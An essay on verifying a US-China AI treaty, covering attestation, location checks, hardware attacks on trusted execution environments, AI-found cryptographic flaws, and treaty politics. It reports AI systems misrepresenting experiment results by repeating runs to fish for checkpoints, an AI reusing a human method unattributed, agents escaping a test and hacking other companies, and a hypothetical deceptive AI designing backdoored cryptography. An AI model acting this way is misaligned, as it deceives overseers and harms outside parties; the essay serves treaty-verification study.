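The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there gets replies within 10 milliseconds. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre. Using several landmarks narrows the area further. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

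The actual bound is looser, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's owner has a private radio link, the same 10 milliseconds allow 1,500 kilometres. Each millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature adds another 100 kilometres by fibre. This precision is enough to detect a chip smuggled to another continent. It is much less useful for a treaty between large states that own their chips legally, because a secret site could be a short drive from the declared one.

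The check also locates the key, not necessarily the chip. An owner who has copied the key can put it in a small computer next to the landmark and use the chip anywhere. Ansari considers signal delay harder to fake than satellite positioning because a cheat would have to relay signals at the speed of light, but an owner with a copied key doesn't need to relay anything.

### Three attacks in 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that extracting such keys can be cheap. They demonstrated three attacks, all using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

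KU Leuven announced that its researchers and the University of Birmingham had developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses a board costing less than 50 euros to defeat both Intel's and AMD's protections. The attack requires only brief access to the server and leaves no trace. In another attack, WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the key Intel's SGX uses for attestation (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). The researchers say anyone with such a key can pass off an exposed machine as genuine SGX hardware (The Hacker News, 2025).

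Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the current type. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. A hobbyist could assemble it with tweezers and a soldering iron.

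| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Attestation on Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation on Intel SGX and TDX, secrets protected by AMD SEV-SNP, and checks that relied on Nvidia's attestation |

The Intel machines in the TEE.fail experiments had every security update, and Intel's system rated them fully trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one of them, which let them sign false reports for any processor. They didn't need to extract a key from an Nvidia chip, because they could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI work with no protection. A treaty violator could do something similar by keeping a few compliant chips to produce the reports.

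The weakness comes from a design compromise. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. To protect a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a simpler form of encryption in which the same data can produce the same scrambled text again, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix this by updating existing processors.

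Intel and AMD don't regard the attacks as failures of their products, because both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no countermeasures.

That position is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, where the customer fears hackers and other customers, and relies on the cloud company to control physical access to its servers. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion controls that access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) cites a report that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. This would be an obstacle for an outside attacker, but an inspected party already has that control.

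### Whether a state could do this to every chip

Ansari divides attackers into companies avoiding rules, well-funded groups, and states with specialised laboratories. A state could open a chip and read or alter its circuits, but Ansari thinks it couldn't do this to thousands of chips one by one. He therefore recommends that treaty hardware aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, so that even a successful attack leaves signs inspectors can find later.

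The 2025 attacks weaken both parts of this argument. Battering RAM leaves no trace, so the processors it defeated are not tamper-evident, although a good seal on the server's case might show that someone had opened it. And if a key can sign for any machine, an attacker who extracts it from one machine can forge attestations for the others.

Inspectors can fix the second problem by keeping a register that ties each key to one chip and requiring a separate reply from every chip. The owner would then need every key. The report that Schneier cites describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, at eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At three minutes each, attacking them all would take 625 hours, or about four working days for twenty technicians. Preparing the equipment and opening the machines would add time, but a government could clearly manage it.

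States should also avoid giving many chips the same secret. Chuang and colleagues attacked the Secret blockchain network, which keeps users' transactions private. Every computer running the network holds the same master key, so extracting the key from one computer exposed the whole network.

### Weaknesses that AI has found in cryptography

A mathematical attack on signatures would be worse, because the attacker wouldn't have to touch any chips. The security of many signature methods depends on the secret key being infeasible to calculate from the public key, as it is so far as anyone knows, even though the reverse calculation is easy. Someone who found a shortcut could calculate a chip's secret key from the public key in its certificate, or calculate the maker's secret key and certify any number of chips that don't exist.

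Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics because a large quantum computer could break the older cryptography.

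Outsiders have tried to use a December 2 advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The NSA told operators to look for such curves but still accepts RSA, an older method, and P-384, a longer curve.

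Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that this doesn't explain why the NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA keys in old equipment, when experts had rated P-256 about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. Google's Chrome browser is also withdrawing trust from some important certificates that use P-256, while keeping their 2,048-bit RSA equivalents. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, reports that Schneier has heard from a reliable source that P-256 is broken. Valsorda's reading is therefore more likely, though nobody has said publicly how much an attack would cost.

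Hash functions are not among the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for, so network taps and hash commitments seem much less exposed than attestation. This is not certain, because the new findings are secret.

Weak encryption also puts the inspected party at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a data centre sends weakly encrypted model weights over a cable, a rival could record them now and decrypt them in a few years.

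### Chips that keep their keys for years

Cryptography built into a chip's circuits can't be updated like software, so it lasts as long as the chip. According to Garrett, most security chips in ordinary computers that are more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. He estimates that physically extracting a key from one costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. Keeping a P-256 key in hardware is still worthwhile for a company if breaking the cryptography mathematically costs more than that. A state trying to escape a treaty could easily afford either attack.

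The difficulty is greater for chips that enforce rules. Ansari describes an earlier design by Petrie, who was also lead author on the main flexHEG proposal, that would spread thousands of small off-switches across an AI chip. Each switch would check a signed licence using an elliptic-curve method and a public key permanently wired into the chip. If the method used one of the weakened curves, an owner could forge licences for every chip at once, and the only fix would be to replace the chips.

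New designs must also anticipate future attacks. Ansari cites an estimate that functions built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A programme starting in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, and its chips would then stay in use for years.

The obvious response is to use post-quantum signatures from the start, and the main American standard for these is ML-DSA. Valsorda considers it sound, but it is also under attack from AI research. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic published separate results in early December that weaken the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. The attack isn't practical, and Valsorda calls it completely theoretical, but Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident that the mathematics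 will hold up in the long run.

HAWK, another post-quantum signature method and a candidate to become a standard, fared worse. A researcher at Anthropic, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, developed an improved attack on it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model worked for about 60 hours. No system in use relied on HAWK, so none had to be changed when the flaw was found.

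The HAWK result is a good example of AI as a checker, because experts could confirm the attack once they saw it. But an AI that can find such attacks is also more dangerous as a designer. Hurst explains that cryptographers can often prove that breaking a signature would require solving a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains unknown. A deceptive AI could supply a signature method with a valid formal proof of this kind while knowing a quick solution to the problem that no person has found. States should therefore not let the AI that designs the verification technology choose its cryptography. They could insist on public methods that many rival experts and AI systems have tried to break, and require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to defeat both.

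### Replacing a key

Otto reports that the NSA's advisory treats the ability to replace cryptography as no less important than its strength. An attestation chip would therefore need to be able to accept new signature software and create a new secret key.

An order to update the chip also needs a signature, and an owner who can forge that signature can install anything. Designers could protect updates with a signature method built entirely from hash functions. Such methods are slower and their signatures are longer, but a chip needs updates only occasionally.

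Inspectors also have to know that the new key is inside the right chip. Normally the chip would show this by signing the new public key with the old secret key. If someone has already broken the old method, that signature proves nothing, and inspectors have to visit the chips again. It is therefore important to change keys before the old method is broken, but states may not learn of a weakness in time. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses they found to the US government within months, but a state that found a similar one might keep it secret and use it.

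### Enclosures and guards

Better physical protection would make the 2025 attacks harder. An attacker would first have to get into a flexHEG's tamper-responding enclosure, without triggering the sensors that wipe the key, to connect anything between the AI chip and its memory. The designers say that a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach and that early versions may have to compromise.

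The sensors must also give very few false alarms, because some versions would blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. If one chip in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a data centre with 200,000 chips would lose 200 a year, worth about $6 million at the price of an H100.

Guards are available sooner. Chuang and colleagues report that since TEE.fail, some users of trusted execution environments have begun to check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only particular processors that they know are in guarded places. These users trust the cloud company, but rival states would have to replace its guards with inspectors, cameras and seals that the owner doesn't control.

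Even if inspectors already guard the building, attestation shows them what software the machines started with, which cameras can't. It also uses so few resources that they can repeat it every minute. But guards can't stop someone from breaking the cryptography mathematically or tampering with the chips during manufacture, so inspectors also need other evidence about the computing.

### Which mechanisms are ready

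Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Require R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. The ratings are based on published literature, not new experiments.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
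|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for finding large computing sites, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Register of AI chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software, requires R&D for versions with strong tamper resistance |
| Attestation | Near-term with commercial products, requires R&D to withstand a state |
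| Counting a chip's operations | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG guarantee processors | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches inside chips | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several states' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

So the tools a treaty most needs are mostly the least developed. Attestation and software location checks are rated as near-term, but they are of limited use to rival states because both depend on keys that an owner could extract for under $1,000 from the processors Chuang and colleagues tested.

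Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about controlling known chips, but they don't rely on attestation alone. They would gather all AI chips into monitored sites and combine functions inside the chips with inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and replay of declared work. If doubts remained, the inspectors would have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this combination technically sufficient mainly because switching off the power always works, so their confidence is not evidence that the functions inside the chips are secure.

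Attestation also cannot reveal chips outside the register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures suggesting that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have no publicly known owner.

In such a system, inspectors could use attestation as an alarm. A missing reply or an unapproved measurement would be good reason to visit the machine, since an honest owner can usually explain either one. If the owner could have opened the machine, a correct reply should not lead inspectors to cancel a visit or skip a replay.

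## Whether better tools would make an agreement more likely

Attestation that can withstand attack by a government still needs years of work, and network taps, memory wipes and zero-knowledge proofs also need more work. AI systems that design these tools could make an agreement more likely only if much of the remaining work is design and states are holding back because they can't verify compliance.

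### Where the work stands in late 2026

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are building these tools, even on an optimistic count. It also says that most of the promising technologies have not yet become working prototypes.

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a meeting of about 40 people in Berkeley as the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. The attendees mostly agreed on a first working system, which resembles Cankaya's own design. Cankaya puts talent and funding first on his list of what the field lacks. AI could ease the shortage of engineers by doing some of the design work, but he also asks for diplomats, fundraisers and people who know the Chinese AI industry.

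Two pilots are under way. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the company that tested memory wipes is connecting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It recomputes some of the recorded outputs and measures how much the results differ. Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded red team, a group that tries to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures.

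Lawfare argues, more optimistically, that the trusted execution environments already on sale are probably enough to start with. The non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this approach together. It may well be enough for a company and a regulator that want to cooperate, but hardly for rival states, given that some attacks on these environments cost under $1,000.

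Hardware is expensive for such a small field. IFP reports that one leading AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack more than $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. It therefore proposes that government and industry form a consortium to set up shared test equipment, partly with donated chips, that engineers could tamper with and break.

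The consortium would also run a competition in which each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. Finally, the consortium would build a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify, and intelligence agencies would look for ways around the monitoring. These tests could expose flaws in how the parts fit together, which a proof about a single device would not cover.

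### What AI can speed up

AI is already good at several of the tasks involved, such as writing formal proofs, drafting small circuits and searching for attacks. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI has sped up the discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities, but finds no comparable change in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including work on the chess program Stockfish and on fast training of a small language model. This suggests that AI will help more with proving a tap's circuit correct, or finding a way past the tap, than with reducing the computation that zero-knowledge proofs need. But that evidence dates from August 2026, and AI is improving quickly.

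Some verification problems may need new inventions, and the research group Epoch AI has tested AI systems on inventive work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a better way of training AI. The benchmark was a recent method, invented by people, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

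On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared equal running times and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules. According to Owen's full report (2026), Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, practically no improvement.

Both models also misrepresented their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. The purpose stated in Fable 5's notes was to "fish for better checkpoints", but the repeats appear only in passing in its write-up and not at all in Sol's.

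Newer models had an easier task because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully solved the task. The agents in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also had trouble changing their approach. They dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings.

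Designing a network tap is a much easier task for an AI than developing a new training method, because engineers already know how to hash traffic and can state what the circuit must do. Misleading write-ups by the AI also matter less, because a sound checker will reject a false proof no matter how many times the AI tries. With enough tries, though, an AI could get a false claim about measurements accepted, such as how much data leaks through a shielded wall, so people would have to repeat the measurements themselves.

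### What still takes time

A factory has to make the devices, technicians have to install them, and inspectors need permission to enter the buildings. AI can do little to shorten these steps. Suppose a project takes 24 months, half for design and checking and half for manufacture and installation. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes

12 ÷ 10 + 12 = 13.2 months.

Even if AI could instantly develop functions to build into AI chips, those functions would still take about four years to spread, according to an estimate that Ansari cites.

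The speed of installation depends on the number of trained people. The world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would fill about 100 data centres the size of xAI's Colossus 1. If a team needed a month at each, ten teams would take ten months. But many of the chips are in smaller buildings, so installation would take longer, and the military in both countries might refuse to let the teams in.

AI progress also brings forward the date by which states need the tools. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. At double speed, progress that once took 24 months takes 12. The verification project above would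 then lose about a month relative to the systems it is meant to monitor, even with much faster design work.

Design is only part of the obstacle, so AI helps most with devices that a factory can make quickly and technicians can attach to existing machines. Governments could shorten the remaining delay by ordering parts, training inspectors and agreeing on access before the designs are finished.

### What AI company employees asked for

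On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports that the signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan describes the tools as something to have ready in case slowing down becomes necessary.

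AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stop. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare. A company that wants to slow down for that reason needs evidence that its competitors are slowing down too.

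IFP has reservations about the statement. The signers give no specific justification for their claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option to pace development is a good response, and their request is general enough to cover many different policies. IFP still wants the tools. If governments made a deal now, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or switch data centres off. With better tools, they could limit only the most dangerous research and let other AI work continue.

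### A plan that relies on verification

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an agreement of this kind in detail. Its scenario, called Plan A, is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

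*Introducing Plan A* explains how the two states would monitor each other:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. The few companies that design and make AI chips may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries watch the factories.
2. They find the existing chips, partly through sales records.
3. They move all these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's machines and make sure nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

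*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment will take one or two years to prepare. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual members of the group behind the plan give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, and an agreement that had to last from 2029 to 2040 would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving intact.

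Some chips would escape the regime. A reader's comment on *Plan A*, the group's list of further research, quotes its estimate for a Chinese government that began diverting chips a year before the deal. Such a government could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, which would fill 300 buildings at 5,000 per building. Keeping that many buildings secret for years would be difficult, and the estimate doesn't include the chance that someone finds them later.

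Hidden chips are less dangerous if a project with less computing power progresses much more slowly. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the usual computing power would be 36 times slower. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement can therefore succeed even if some chips stay hidden, but only if it achieves its purpose within about that time.

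The monitored chips would also become a danger if the agreement failed. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls them "dry tinder". Plan A lets the world keep building data centres and mainly restricts research into better algorithms, so companies could quickly turn an enormous amount of computing power back to the forbidden research. This is a serious weakness in an agreement with roughly even odds of lasting. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's creators, acknowledges that limiting the number of chips would reduce the danger and be easier to enforce.

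Larsen lists much unfinished work in *Plan A*. The technical work includes equipping existing data centres so that they can only run models, not train them, and finding out whether anyone can prevent the theft of weights. The political questions include how the Chinese Communist Party would view a deal, how often comparable agreements have failed, and whether a less demanding version would be easier to negotiate. Larsen says the group knows much more about AI than about its politics. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection, hidden channels and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or is behind schedule.

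The timetable looks worse than it did in July. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom worked on the plan, now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. That is two years before the deal in their scenario.

### Friedman's objection

Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter, thinks Plan A confuses a shared interest with a workable bargain. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who gets access to advanced research, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms would attract Beijing, but he expects them to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In his view, verification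 can't make a deal possible if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

He also disputes the claim that the system would work without trust. The parties would have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the initial declarations of how many chips exist. They would also have to accept the rules for classifying work and the bodies that settle disputes, and believe that the other side wouldn't use inspections to spy. A formal proof about a network tap helps only with trust in the monitoring hardware.

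Perfect monitoring would show whether a state had kept its obligations, but it wouldn't give the state a reason to keep them after an election, a change of leader or a shift in relative power. Neither China nor the United States has all the abilities that the plan requires. China can direct its companies but is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure about military work. The United States is better at auditing and openness but can't easily take command of private laboratories. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would want something in return for their help with the chip supply.

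Friedman doesn't reject cooperation or verification research. He would have countries start with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of certain activities, allowing limited inspections of civilian data centres, setting up crisis hotlines and easing some export controls in exchange for concessions.

### When a tool could change a state's decision

The usual argument that better tools would help is that fear of undetected cheating is an obstacle to agreement. Harack and colleagues argue that political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if others comply. At Cankaya's workshop, supporters of this view said that people who take part in the AI race despite considering it reckless usually justify doing so by saying that their rivals won't stop. Others replied that governments currently think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, and that verification alone won't change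 their minds. The participants reached no consensus.

A simple calculation shows where the two arguments part. Let g be what a state gains if both sides comply, compared with having no agreement. Let L be its loss if the other side cheats undetected, q the chance of that happening, and c the cost of being inspected, including exposed secrets. Signing is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × g − q × L − c > 0.

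The table uses made-up values of L = 40 and c = 3 for two deals, one worth 10 to the state and one worth 2.

| Chance of undetected cheating | Value of signing the good deal | Value of signing the poor deal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −8 | −13.6 |
| 5% | 4.5 | −3.1 |
| 0% | 7 | −1 |

Better detection makes the good deal worth signing. But as Friedman points out, the poor deal isn't worth signing even if cheating is impossible. Tools that expose fewer secrets would help a little by lowering c. If c fell from 3 to 1, the poor deal would be worth 1 when cheating was impossible.

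Tools can also change g by allowing other kinds of deal. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) observes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, whereas verification tools would allow them to be turned back on. A state that refuses to give up its whole AI industry might agree to give up large training runs. This answers part of Friedman's objection, since the division of benefits depends partly on what the parties can verify. But it doesn't help if the parties disagree about who should lead.

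### What the test-ban talks suggest

The negotiations over nuclear testing are a useful comparison because governments worked on the science and the politics at the same time. In 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 180 monitoring stations could police a complete ban on tests. Further research made verification look harder. Within months, new data from American tests showed that underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Scientists also worked out that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would shake the ground much less.

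Later research made nuclear tests look easier to detect. In 1959 the American defence research agency ARPA began Project Vela to improve detection. As seismology improved, the United States reduced its demand from twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory to seven. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, offered no more than three, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

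In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each state could detect such tests for itself. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. Verification therefore strongly influenced which tests the treaty covered, but the willingness to sign had other causes. The first Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions, went into orbit two months after the signing.

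The counter-argument to Friedman fits a later case better. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it didn't enter into force until 1990, partly because the Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the two governments then agreed on new verification rules. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit the experiment with helping arms control progress. The governments had already accepted the treaty's main terms, so better measurement could remove a remaining obstacle.

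The ability to detect nuclear tests has not been enough to bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, into force. Its worldwide monitoring network has detected North Korea's tests, but several of the states whose ratification the treaty requires have not ratified it.

These cases suggest that AI-designed tools would help most with an agreement whose terms both sides already want. The early setback could also happen again. If AI systems search hard for ways to cheat, they will find some, and governments may become less willing to sign until engineers have dealt with those methods. Finding them before the signing is still better than finding them after.

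### Prospects between the United States and China

On November 24, 2026, the non-profit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve researchers, including several from China (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that verification could make more cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. It discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that people can check, and how to develop the tools in ways both countries trust. It presents three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, as complementary.

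The paper is a sign of progress, because Cankaya's workshop had found essentially no Chinese research community working on AI treaties. But Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with the authorities and industry. Researchers from both countries can evidently agree on what to study, but that is weak evidence about what their governments would sign.

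Talks on AI safety, a first step toward an agreement, were an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing formally announced the talks, while Washington had issued no matching statement. It also warns that competition over chips and military uses leaves any such talks vulnerable to suspicions about intent, access and relative advantage.

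IFP's recommendations illustrate the problem Friedman describes. It wants the United States to use the talks to prepare verification measures with China. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which it thinks could widen America's advantage over China in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. IFP says a larger lead would give Washington more leverage and more time to manage risks. But China might conclude that an agreement would keep it in second place. Better network taps wouldn't resolve that concern, although a deal that eased some controls in return for inspections might.

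### Whether a state would accept a tool designed by its rival's AI

Suppose the two governments do want a deal, and an American AI has produced the best design for a network tap. China would have good reason to be suspicious even if the design came with a formal proof, because the proof's specification could miss some flaws. China's AI reviewers might miss them too. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the leading American ones, so they might not recognise a trick that the American AI could invent.

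Often neither state would have to accept the other's design. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that Cankaya's system requires both sides to trust only simple analogue parts they can inspect. The inspecting party can therefore have its own AI design the tap it supplies. The states would need to agree on the specification and the format of the records, which are short enough for people to negotiate line by line.

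Both sides have to share some tools, such as a zero-knowledge proof system. A state could accept a rival's published method for such a tool if its own experts had tried for long enough to break it and failed. It should be much more reluctant to accept a finished chip or an AI inspector from the rival.

Leaders might refuse a rival's design even after their engineers had approved it, because they would have to defend the decision to their armed forces and political opponents. The Joint Verification Experiment avoided this problem by letting each side bring its own instruments and compare the results. AI could greatly reduce the time engineers need to produce a second, independent design, though each state would still have to allow the other's equipment into its facilities.
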